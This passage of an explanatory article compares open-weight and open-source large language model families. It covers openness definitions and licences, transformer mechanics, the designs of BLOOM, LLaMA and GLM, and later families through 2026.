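# Open-weight and open-source large language model families: how they differ in architecture, size, training and licence

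## What an open model release contains and how the network works

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one small piece at a time. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that the developer sets by training the network on text. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and share the altered version. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have all released well-known open-weight models, usually as families of several sizes under a shared name, followed by newer generations.

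"Open-weight" and "open-source" differ in meaning because a developer can publish a model's weights while holding back nearly everything that went into making them. News reports and company announcements often treat the two terms as the same.

### The parts of a release

The weights come as one or more large files. To use them, a person also needs a description of the network's architecture and inference code, which loads the files and runs the network. Training code is separate and larger. It cleans and filters the text, sets the options for a training run and adjusts the weights. Another component is the training data or, if that is not released, an account of where it came from.

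Some developers also publish intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) or training logs. Meta, for example, released a logbook with its 2022 model OPT. Most releases come with a technical report or a shorter "model card", and a licence, the contract that governs use.

Weights and inference code are enough to run a model privately or to train it further on one's own documents, but they are of little use for finding out how the model came to behave as it does. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes how researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a model by the research institute Ai2, and then used checkpoints to follow how the model memorised or forgot it. Someone with only the final weights could also train a model on new facts, but could not be sure that those facts were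 absent from its earlier training data.

The developer of a closed model publishes none of the main components and offers only access. An open-weight model comes with its weights and usually inference code. An open-source model adds the training code and either the data or a thorough account of it, under terms that allow any use. Many releases fall in between. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example, since Nvidia publishes much but not all of their training data.

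### The 2024 definition and the quarrel over data

The Open Source Initiative is the nonprofit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. In October 2024 it issued a counterpart for AI. Under this definition the Open Source Initiative counts a system as open source if people may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the materials that a person would need to change the system, so the definition requires three things:

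- The parameters, under terms that the initiative approves.
- The complete code for processing the data, training the system and running it, under an approved open-source licence.
- "Data information": enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This includes a full description of all the data, with its origin, selection, labelling and filtering, and lists of whatever is publicly available or for sale, with directions for getting it.

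Intermediate checkpoints appear in the text only as an example of what a developer might add.

The quarrel concerns the data. In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, training data falls into four classes. Open data, which anyone may copy and reshare, "must be shared". For public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online, and for obtainable data, which they can get or buy, the developer must say where to find it. Unshareable data, such as patients' records, needs only a detailed description. (The duty to share open data is clearer in these answers than in the definition, whose own wording speaks of descriptions and lists.)

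The initiative made the exemption mainly because laws that let a developer train on a text often forbid sharing it, and because privacy rules protect medical records. A contributor to the Open Source Initiative's discussion forum gave the example of European copyright law, whose exceptions for text and data mining let developers copy protected works but not put them online. If the definition required the complete dataset, no model trained under those exceptions could qualify. The initiative also says that the volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for modifying a system. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, supported the definition partly because it does not disqualify a large amount of otherwise open work.

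Critics reply that this gives up the substance of openness. In the forum thread *The Missing Third Leg*, a member who posts as Sam pointed to Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. OpenAI released its code and weights under an approved licence, but published little more of the data than links to outside sources and a small sample of subtitles. In another thread, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a participant argued that the French company Mistral can put an approved licence on its weights and profit from the word "open" while disclosing none of the data or code behind them. This second complaint does not really apply to the 2024 definition, which Mistral's Mixtral fails, but it does show that an approved licence on the weights does not guarantee disclosure of the data or code.

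Whether a description of the training data is enough depends on its purpose. A good description may let a hospital assemble a similar dataset from its own records and train a comparable model, but checking whether the original data included a particular book or the answers to a particular test requires the data itself. The initiative accepts this limit, saying that its definition enables full reproducibility without requiring it.

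In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers approved a non-binding text that avoids the dispute by treating openness as a spectrum with four labels. According to the Open Source Initiative, which helped to draft the text, the ministers' definition of "Open Source AI" broadly follows the 2024 definition, with one stricter rule that developers may withhold data only where sharing it is legally or technically impossible.

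| G7 label | Weights and inference code | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Yes | Yes | All | Open-source |
| Open Source AI | Yes | Yes | All, or a detailed description of whatever cannot be shared | Open-source |
| Open Weights AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Open-source |
| Weights Available AI | Yes | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose, region or commercial activity |

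In everyday usage, "open-weight" loosely covers both of the lower grades. Lambert classes Meta's Llama as open-weight, although its licence restricts use. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes Llama 2 as "never open source" and calls its launch open innovation instead. Other schemes make finer distinctions; the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, for instance, grades a release on 17 components.

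### How many models qualify

Few prominent models meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components or because of their legal terms. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences. Lambert, who looks at components, lists BLOOM as fully open, but the volunteers also considered legal terms. The initiative stresses that these results were part of drafting the definition and are not certifications.

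The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none ships the data recipe that the 2024 definition of open-source AI requires. The criteria Mozilla prints beside this result, however, are the ten points of the older definition of open-source software, such as free redistribution and no discrimination against fields of use. None of the ten concerns training data, so a release without the recipe fails the AI definition but can still meet the printed criteria.

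Mozilla's finding is about "notable" models, meaning those that attract attention. Fully open models do exist, and Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium in its introduction for releasing weights, data and training code. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database that scores releases on their data, code, documentation and licences, puts YuLan-Mini, Apertus (the Swiss model), BLOOMZ, OLMo and SmolLM at the top of its list.

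Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But a count by the analyst firm RedMonk, *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), gives much the same result. Of the 68 models surveyed, 28 were closed. Half of the other 40 fell under the G7's "Open Weights" and half under "Weights Available", with none in the two upper grades. DeepSeek came closest, having published some code for reinforcement learning and distillation, though not its full pipeline. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they were not competitive with the models it included. The two surveys therefore agree, but they cover the same part of the market.

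### One token's path through the network

Almost all the models in these surveys are decoder-only transformers or close relatives. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017, and its basic structure has stayed the same since. To continue the unfinished sentence "The books on the shelf" with "are", the network must connect the last word with "books", three words earlier.

A small program called the tokeniser first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. It replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The network then looks up each number in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of learned weights per vocabulary entry. If "shelf" is a single token, its row is a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. The length of this vector is the model's width, which stays the same throughout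 the network.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Every layer has the same structure but its own weights. Each has two parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

Attention begins by multiplying each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the other token's value flows across. For all tokens at once the calculation is

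Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and dₖ is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of a query and a key. Longer vectors tend to give larger dot products, and dividing by √dₖ corrects for that. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total of the row, which turns the scores in each row into positive weights that add up to one. Multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the values. A decoder-only model also blocks every score that links a token to a later one, so information flows only forwards through the text.

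Suppose "shelf" has scaled scores of 2 for "books", 1 for itself and 0 for each of the other three words. Softmax converts these scores to weights of about 0.56, 0.21 and 0.08, respectively. More than half of the information "shelf" receives therefore comes from "books", and it can include the fact that the subject is plural. These numbers are invented, and real attention patterns are seldom so easy to interpret.

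One such calculation, with its own three matrices, is called a head. A layer runs many heads in parallel, so one can track grammatical number while another tracks the topic. In a model with a width of 4,096 and 32 heads per layer, each head typically works with vectors of 128 numbers. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix. During generation, programs store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid computing them again.

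The layer does not replace the token's vector with the result. It adds the result to the vector, a step known as residual addition. The sum then goes to the feed-forward network, which in its basic form computes

FFN(x) = W₂ f(W₁x)

where x is the token's vector, W₁ expands it (to four times the width in the original design), f is a simple nonlinear function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and W₂ shrinks the outcome back. Many recent models have a mixture of experts here, with many such networks of which each token uses a few. A second residual addition completes the layer. Because each part only adds to the vector, what an early layer has contributed can survive to the end of the stack. Two further ingredients, a signal for word order and a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range, vary from family to family.

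After the last layer, the network multiplies the final vector of "shelf" by an output matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, perhaps 0.4 for "are", 0.2 for "were", and tiny amounts for most of the rest. The inference code picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

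In a model with a width of 4,096, the four attention matrices in each layer hold about 67 million numbers and the two feed-forward matrices about 134 million. Thirty-two such layers hold 6.4 billion numbers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the embedding and output matrices bring the total to 6.7 billion. At two bytes per number, the weight files are a download of roughly 13 gigabytes.

### Pretraining, post-training and the two kinds of model

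All of these numbers start out essentially random. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and compares its predictions with the token that comes next. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. An algorithm works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch of text.

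The result is a base model, which continues text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?", it may well answer, but it may also produce more quiz questions, since web pages contain both patterns. Post-training makes the model more useful. Developers commonly train it on example conversations, then on judgements of which of two answers is better, and on mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. This usually changes the network's weights but not its structure. The resulting chat model, often labelled "instruct", takes input in a set format with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and it tends to perform worse without them.

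Products built on a chat model contain more than the model itself. For agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the language model from its harness, the surrounding code that writes prompts, calls tools and tracks progress. A download of the weights does not include the harness.

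Many developers publish both the base model and the chat model, but some publish only the chat model, which leaves outsiders without the cleaner starting point for their own training. Pretraining and post-training also use different data, and a developer can disclose the web pages used in pretraining while keeping the conversations and human judgements used in post-training secret. The European Open Source AI Index therefore scores the base model and the end-user model separately on both data and weights.

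## BLOOM, LLaMA and ChatGLM: three designs from 2022 and 2023

In 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a decoder-only transformer with 175 billion parameters, but did not release the weights. Over the next three years several groups set out to build comparable models that others could download. BLOOM, from an international research collaboration, and GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu, both appeared in the summer of 2022. Meta's LLaMA followed in February 2023 and ChatGLM-6B, a small chat model in the GLM line, in March. Their developers had different users in mind, which influenced the models' sizes and vocabularies and, for GLM, what the network was trained to predict.

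### Who built them, and for whom

BLOOM began with a French public grant of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, and French researchers in language processing formed the core of the project, which took the name BigScience and grew to more than 1,200 registered participants. As Le Scao, Fan and colleagues explain in *BLOOM* (2022), few organisations could afford to train a large model and most of those kept the result private, so most researchers had no part in the work. As a result, most large models were trained mainly on English text.

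BLOOM's training text covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Any three people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select the sources and guide the processing. The project trained six models, with 560 million, 1.1 billion, 1.7 billion, 3 billion, 7.1 billion and 176 billion parameters. Training the largest took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 processors, of which one or two failed in an average week.

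Meta's team was more concerned with the cost of running a model. In 2022, DeepMind had published rules for dividing a fixed training budget between a larger network and more text. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, objected that these rules leave out the cost of using the model after training. Every answer costs money to generate, so a small network trained for longer than the rules advise can end up cheaper than a large one of the same quality. The rules suggested about 200 billion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter model, but Meta's 7B model was still improving after a trillion. LLaMA came in four sizes, with 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion parameters, all trained on publicly available text. Training the largest took about three weeks on 2,048 A100s. Meta released the weights to researchers only.

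GLM-130B's developers chose its size to suit the hardware its users were likely to have. At two bytes per parameter, 130 billion parameters take up 260 gigabytes, which fits into a server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. BLOOM's 176 billion parameters take up 352 gigabytes, so they need a server with the more expensive 80-gigabyte A100s. In *GLM-130B*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2022) also used a form of quantisation, storing most of the weights in four bits each. This cut the memory requirement to about 70 gigabytes, which fits on four RTX 3090 gaming cards, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they did the same to BLOOM, its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 64 per cent to 48 per cent at best. The team had also applied several times for the weights of Meta's OPT-175B, to which access was restricted, without getting them.

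ChatGLM-6B came out on 14 March 2023, the same day a chat version of GLM-130B went online as a hosted service. In the report *ChatGLM*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain that the model was given 6.2 billion parameters so that the developers could try out training methods quickly and anyone with a consumer graphics card could run it at four bits per weight. The model attracted far more attention than they had expected. BLOOM, LLaMA and GLM-130B were base models, whereas ChatGLM-6B had already been post-trained, mostly on example conversations that the developers had written themselves.

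### The designs side by side

The table sets out two sizes each of BLOOM and LLaMA beside GLM-130B.

| | BLOOM-7.1B | BLOOM-176B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | GLM-130B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 30 | 70 | 32 | 80 | 70 |
| Width | 4,096 | 14,336 | 4,096 | 8,192 | 12,288 |
| Heads per layer | 32 | 112 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| Vocabulary | 250,680 | 250,680 | 32,000 | 32,000 | about 130,000 |
| Position method | ALiBi | ALiBi | Rotary | Rotary | Rotary |
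| Normalisation | LayerNorm, before each part of a layer | LayerNorm, before each part of a layer | RMSNorm, before each part of a layer | RMSNorm, before each part of a layer | LayerNorm, after each part of a layer (DeepNorm) |
| Activation | GELU | GELU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | GeGLU |
| Context length | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Training objective | Next token | Next token | Next token | Next token | Blank infilling |

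ChatGLM-6B also has a context of 2,048 tokens. The models in the table have much the same basic structure, and in each one the width divided by the number of heads is 128.

ALiBi and rotary embeddings both make attention depend on how far apart tokens are, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm both rescale vectors. GELU is a smooth version of the function that sets negative numbers to zero. SwiGLU and GeGLU add a gate to the feed-forward network, which requires a third matrix.

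The models differ most in their vocabularies because they were trained on different mixes of languages. BLOOM's team tried 150,000 entries and settled on 250,000 so that the tokeniser would not split words in any of its languages into many more pieces than a tokeniser made for that language alone. GLM-130B's entries are split about evenly between English and Chinese. LLaMA's data is mostly English, and its tokeniser represents characters missing from its vocabulary as single bytes.

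The builders had little direct evidence for some of their other choices, because nobody could afford to train a 100-billion-parameter model several times to compare components. BigScience compared position methods on 1.3-billion-parameter models and found that ALiBi worked better than rotary embeddings, though Le Scao and colleagues on the project doubted whether results at that size would carry over to the full model. The GLM team tested a 110-million-parameter model and found rotary embeddings better than ALiBi. Meta's team mostly borrowed from earlier models. For example, it took its gated activation from Google's PaLM and rotary embeddings from the GPT-Neo models of the open research group EleutherAI.

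### Filling blanks instead of continuing text

GLM stands for General Language Model, a method introduced in 2021, when understanding text and generating it usually required different networks. Google's BERT let each token attend to the words on both sides of it, which helped with classifying text, but it could not readily generate text. The GPT models could, but each token could attend only to earlier ones. *GLM* (Du, Qian and colleagues, 2021) combined the two approaches by removing pieces of a text and training one network to restore them in sequence.

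Take "The books on the shelf are" and suppose that each word is one token. A training step then goes as follows.

1. The program picks spans at random, here "on" and "shelf are". Span lengths average three tokens, and the program keeps picking until the spans cover at least 15 per cent of the text.
2. It replaces each span with a single blank, which leaves "The books ▢ the ▢". A long span and a short one leave the same blank, so the network gets no hint of how many words are missing.
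3. It places the removed spans after the damaged text in random order, say "shelf are" and then "on", with a marker at the start of each.
4. It restricts attention. Tokens in the damaged text attend to one another in both directions but never to the removed spans. A token in a removed span attends to all of the damaged text and to the span tokens that come before it.
5. The network predicts the spans one token at a time: "shelf", "are", an end marker, then "on" and another end marker. Because it has to produce the end marker itself, it learns how much text a blank calls for.

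Training maximises the probability of the missing pieces. With the damaged text written as *D*, the quantity for this example is

log p(shelf are | D) + log p(on | D, shelf are)

and the probability of each span is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, taken from left to right. Over many steps the random order makes the network practise restoring each span with and without the others in view. Plain next-token prediction instead maximises

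log p(The) + log p(books | The) + log p(on | The books) + …

A next-token model must predict "on" from "The books" alone. GLM can also use "the" and "shelf are", which make "on" far more likely than a word like "about".

The network learns from fewer tokens with blank infilling, because this method produces an error signal only for the tokens that the program removed, while next-token prediction produces one for every token in the text. GLM-130B partly offset this by mixing two kinds of blank. In 30 per cent of its blank-infilling sequences, the program removed short spans as above. In the other 70 per cent, it kept the opening of the text and replaced the rest with one long blank of random length. This is close to ordinary text generation, except that attention within the opening runs both ways. People use the finished model in the same way, by supplying a prompt with a blank at the end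 for the model to fill.

The original method also gave every token two position numbers, one for the place of its blank in the damaged text and another for its place within the span. GLM-130B uses only one because the team believed that two could not work with rotary embeddings. The team found instructions for combining two position numbers with rotary embeddings only after weeks of training.

Zeng and colleagues attribute much of GLM-130B's accuracy to bidirectional attention. The model scored 80.2 per cent on LAMBADA, but dropped to roughly the level of GPT-3, which scored 76.2, when they restricted it to attention in one direction. This shows that GLM-130B relies on bidirectional attention, but it is weaker evidence that bidirectional attention makes a model better, since a network trained with it will naturally do worse without it. A fairer test would be to train both kinds of model from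 scratch with the same computing budget.

### BigScience's comparison

BigScience ran such a test before it settled on a design for BLOOM. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, compared three architectures:

- An ordinary decoder, as in GPT-3.
- A decoder with two-way attention over the prompt, as in GLM.
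- An encoder-decoder, the layout of the original 2017 transformer, in which one stack of layers processes the input and another writes the output.

Each model was trained on 168 billion tokens, either to predict the next token or to fill in masked spans. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, but both needed about the same amount of computation because each token in an encoder-decoder passes through only one of the two stacks. None of the masked versions used GLM's exact method, which shuffles the spans.

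Immediately after pretraining on next-token prediction, the ordinary decoder averaged 44.2 per cent on a broad set of tasks for which it had seen no examples. The two-way decoder reached 43.5 and the encoder-decoder 39.9, while random guessing would score 32.9. On a smaller set of tasks, all three were within a point of guessing, so those results are not very informative. The 0.7-point gap between the decoders is small, especially as the two-way version computed its error on only half as many tokens. In that version, a token in the prompt can attend to the token it would have to predict, so the prompt has to be left out of the error calculation.

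The researchers then fine-tuned the models on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions. This reversed the order, and models that had learned to fill in masked spans did best. The encoder-decoder led, with the two-way decoder close behind on the broad set of tasks.

The result is limited evidence for GLM's design in chat models, even though nearly all of them are fine-tuned, because the fine-tuning tasks were academic datasets, many with short answers. Wang and colleagues warned that the winning model might not suit open-ended writing, at which ordinary decoders excel. They also found that a developer can turn a decoder trained on next-token prediction into a two-way decoder by changing the attention rule and continuing training on masked text, because both have the same weights and layers. A model converted this way needed 30 per cent of the tokens that training from scratch would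 have taken to reach the same loss.

BLOOM became an ordinary decoder, and LLaMA is one too.

### Counting the parameters

The published sizes follow from the table with a little multiplication, in which d stands for the width. LLaMA's feed-forward network has three matrices because of its gate, and to keep the total unchanged Meta made them narrower. They expand the vector to two thirds of the usual 4d, which for LLaMA-7B comes to 11,008 after rounding up to a multiple of 256. With d = 4,096:

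- Four attention matrices, per layer: 4d² = 67.1 million
- Feed-forward network, per layer: 3 × d × 11,008 = 135.3 million
- 32 layers: 32 × 202.4 million = 6.48 billion
- Embedding and output matrices: 2 × 32,000 × d = 0.26 billion
- Total: 6.74 billion

This is the 6.7 billion that Meta reports for the model it calls 7B. The normalisation weights add less than 0.3 million.

BLOOM uses the older feed-forward network, whose two d × 4d matrices hold 8d² parameters per layer. Attention brings that to 12d². The largest model has 70 layers and d = 14,336, so its layers hold 12 × 70 × 14,336² = 172.6 billion parameters. The vocabulary matrix adds 3.6 billion, counted once because BLOOM uses the same matrix to look tokens up and to score them at the end. The total is 176.2 billion.

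The BLOOM paper gives a vocabulary of 250,680 but leaves unclear whether this includes the 200 reserved tokens it mentions. The calculation shows that it does not, because the result matches the published total of 176,247 million parameters only if the embedding matrix has 250,880 rows (and some 13 million biases and normalisation weights are included). GLM-130B's gated layers also hold 12d² parameters each, which gives 126.8 billion excluding the vocabulary.

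A large vocabulary takes up a greater share of the parameters in a small model. BLOOM's accounts for about 2 per cent of the parameters in the 176-billion-parameter version, 15 per cent in BLOOM-7.1B and 46 per cent in the smallest model, leaving that model only about 300 million for its layers. In LLaMA-7B, the two vocabulary matrices account for 4 per cent. LLaMA-7B therefore has more parameters in its layers than BLOOM-7.1B, 6.5 billion against 6.0 billion, even though BLOOM-7.1B is nominally larger.

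### The first results

Touvron and colleagues reported that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of its parameters. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense tests for which they list both models. Its lead was wide on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage (78.1 against 60.5), and tiny on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of a text (79.2 against 78.9). GPT-3 led on the other two by about a point each. LLaMA-13B also did better on school reading-comprehension exams. The GPT-3 scores came from earlier papers, so small gaps may partly reflect differences in testing. LLaMA-13B's main practical advantage was that it ran on a single GPU.

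LLaMA-65B was competitive with PaLM, Google's closed model with 540 billion parameters, on most of the common-sense tests. It scored lower on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 63.4 per cent against PaLM's 69.3. LLaMA's developers suspected that this was because its training data contained too few books and academic papers.

GLM-130B scored 44.8 on MMLU, 0.9 points above GPT-3 and 12.7 above BLOOM, and was still improving when the team's time on the computing cluster ran out. Its clearest win over GPT-3 came on BIG-bench-lite, a set of 24 unusual tasks. It scored 13.3 against GPT-3's 4.4 with no examples in the prompt, but only 15.1 against 13.2 with three examples. The training data probably explains part of this pattern. About 5 per cent of GLM-130B's training tokens came from tasks phrased as instructions, so it had been trained to follow instructions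 without examples, while GPT-3 had to pick up the format from examples. The team excluded tests that were too close to those tasks, which removes the most obvious unfairness but not the general benefit of training on instructions.

BLOOM's English results were modest for its size. On HELM, a broad evaluation run at Stanford University, it was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 and behind OPT. It solved 15.5 per cent of a standard set of programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 15.8 per cent for LLaMA-13B. Its strength was in other languages. Given one example, it translated Hindi into English better than M2M-100, a model built for translation (35.1 against 27.9 on a measure of overlap with human translations). But it could barely translate between Swahili and Yoruba, because it had seen very little text in either language.

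MMLU is the one test that all these models took. Guessing yields 25 per cent.

| Model | Released | Parameters | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175B | 43.9 |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176B | about 32 |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130B | 44.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 6.7B | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 13B | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65.2B | 63.4 |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | 6.2B | 25.2 |
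| ChatGLM2-6B | June 2023 | 6B | 45.2 |
| ChatGLM3-6B (base) | October 2023 | 6B | 61.4 |
| GLM-4-9B | June 2024 | 9B | 74.7 |

ChatGLM-6B did no better than chance, and worse than chance on some other tests. Zeng and colleagues list a score of exactly zero on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks in which random guessing should get some answers right. That suggests the model often failed to answer in the form the test required, so its scores may understate its ability.

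Its successors of about the same size outscored GPT-3 within three months and nearly matched LLaMA-65B within eight. The last gain looks slightly larger than it was, because the October figure is for a base model and the earlier ones are for chat models. The attention design changed somewhat, but Zeng and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to better and more varied data and to longer training. By June 2024 GLM-4-9B had outscored LLaMA-65B with about a seventh of its parameters.

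## The main families since 2023 and the sizes they come in

Meta and Zhipu kept building on their early models, and by 2026 each had released an open-weight model with more than 700 billion parameters. BigScience, planned as a year-long workshop, never trained a successor to BLOOM at that scale. Many other developers also began releasing open-weight models.

Most of the large releases are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their size is therefore written as two figures, so "744B / 40B" means 744 billion parameters in total, of which 40 billion are active for each token.

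### From LLaMA to Muse

Llama 2 came out in July 2023 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 with 8 and 70 billion, and three months later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, about six times the size of the largest original LLaMA model. It is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters to process each token. That September, Meta also released smaller Llama 3.2 models for phones, with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

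Llama 4, which came out in April 2025, was Meta's first mixture of experts. Its two released versions, Scout and Maverick, have 109B and 400B parameters in total, but both use 17B per token. Maverick takes up about as much memory as Llama 3.1 405B but needs roughly a twenty-fourth of the computation per token in its layers.

Meta then dropped the Llama name. On 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a dense model with 29.6 billion parameters for use on people's own machines. The much larger Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816B / 42B and its context window as a million tokens, and describes it as a model for coding and long agentic tasks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as a version of Meta's own Muse Spark line, so it is not a separate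 design for outsiders. The model's vocabulary has 202,048 entries, the same number as Llama 4's, which suggests that Meta kept the tokeniser.

### From ChatGLM to GLM-5.4

Zhipu's models grew faster. The company released the 9B GLM-4 in 2024, followed in July 2025 by GLM-4.5, with 355B total parameters and 32B active per token, and a smaller "Air" version at 106B / 12B. GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 744B / 40B. It is 120 times the size of ChatGLM-6B, released less than three years earlier, but uses only about six times as many parameters per token.

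The next releases changed much less. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection of model designs, GLM-5.1 kept the network of GLM-5 and gained its skill at long coding tasks from further post-training. GLM-5.2 kept the 744-billion-parameter backbone but raised the context window from 202,752 tokens to 1,048,576. GLM-5.3 came out in August, the same month as a smaller GLM at 320B / 18B. The family's name mostly no longer describes its models. The download page for *GLM-5.3* gives instructions for loading it as a causal language model, which predicts text from left to right, rather than as a network for filling blanks.

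Zhipu introduced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, at first without its weights. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes the company's plan to release them after "necessary safety hardening". The model has about 750 billion parameters in 78 layers, but it runs 28 of those layers twice for each token, which makes the computation equivalent to 106 layers. The second pass takes extra time but adds almost nothing to the size of the weight files. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026), a news report on the API's launch on 2 December, rates the model as comparable to ones with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, though such comparisons depend heavily on the tests chosen. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that Zhipu's next model will be significantly larger.

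### After BLOOM

The projects most similar to BLOOM also publish their data and code, but for years their models were much smaller. Ai2 released its first OLMo in February 2024 and Olmo 3, which includes reasoning models, in November 2025. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It resembles BLOOM most in purpose, since public institutions built it and its training text covers more than a thousand languages.

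Marin, which Lambert also places among the projects that release weights, data and code, released a much larger base model on 17 November 2026, with 535B total and 22.8B active parameters. It has three times as many total parameters as BLOOM but uses about an eighth as many on each token, because BLOOM is dense. The total determines how much memory a user needs, and the active count largely determines how much computation each token takes. The model also came out too late for Mozilla's September survey.

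### Ten other families

Four of the ten families come from China. Alibaba's Qwen covers the widest range of sizes, from models that run on a phone to Qwen3.5, at 397B / 17B. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, became widely known in January 2025 through R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its V4 models of April 2026 are 284B / 13B and 1.6T / 49B.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has a trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, released a year later, has nearly three times as many. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks K3's November update, Kimi K3.1 Pro, first among open-weight models. MiniMax's models from early 2026 have 230B total parameters and 10B active, while M3, released in June, has 428B total and 23B active.

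Mistral, based in Paris, released its first model, with 7 billion parameters, in September 2023. Its Large 4 model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the company previewed the model in early October and held back the weights for three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

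The other five are American:

- Gemma is Google's open-weight line, separate from its closed Gemini models. All the Gemma 4 models are small enough for a phone, a laptop or a single workstation.
- OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.
- Nemotron is the work of Nvidia, which sells the chips that most models run on. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of a study by Hugging Face, explains that many of Nvidia's releases are tuned to its own hardware and serve to show off what it can do.
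- Inkling comes from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The first model, in July 2026, was very large (975B / 41B). Inkling 2 Mini, in November, has only 26.4 billion parameters and runs its middle 12 layers three times.
- Ergo is the newest. Amazon (2026) released it on 1 December for software engineering and for agents that do office work. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) lists 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active.

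The next table lists the smallest and largest models in each family, mostly from Raschka's gallery. All were released in 2026 except gpt-oss and the smallest Qwen, which came out in 2025. Models with a single figure for size are dense.

| Family (developer) | Latest open-weight release | Smallest | Largest | Context window of the largest (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | 29.6B | 816B / 42B | 1 million |
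| GLM (Zhipu) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 320B / 18B | 744B / 40B | 1 million |
| Marin (Marin) | 535B base model, November 2026 | one size | 535B / 22.8B | 262,144 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Experimental 125B model, August 2026 | 0.6B | 397B / 17B | 262,144 |
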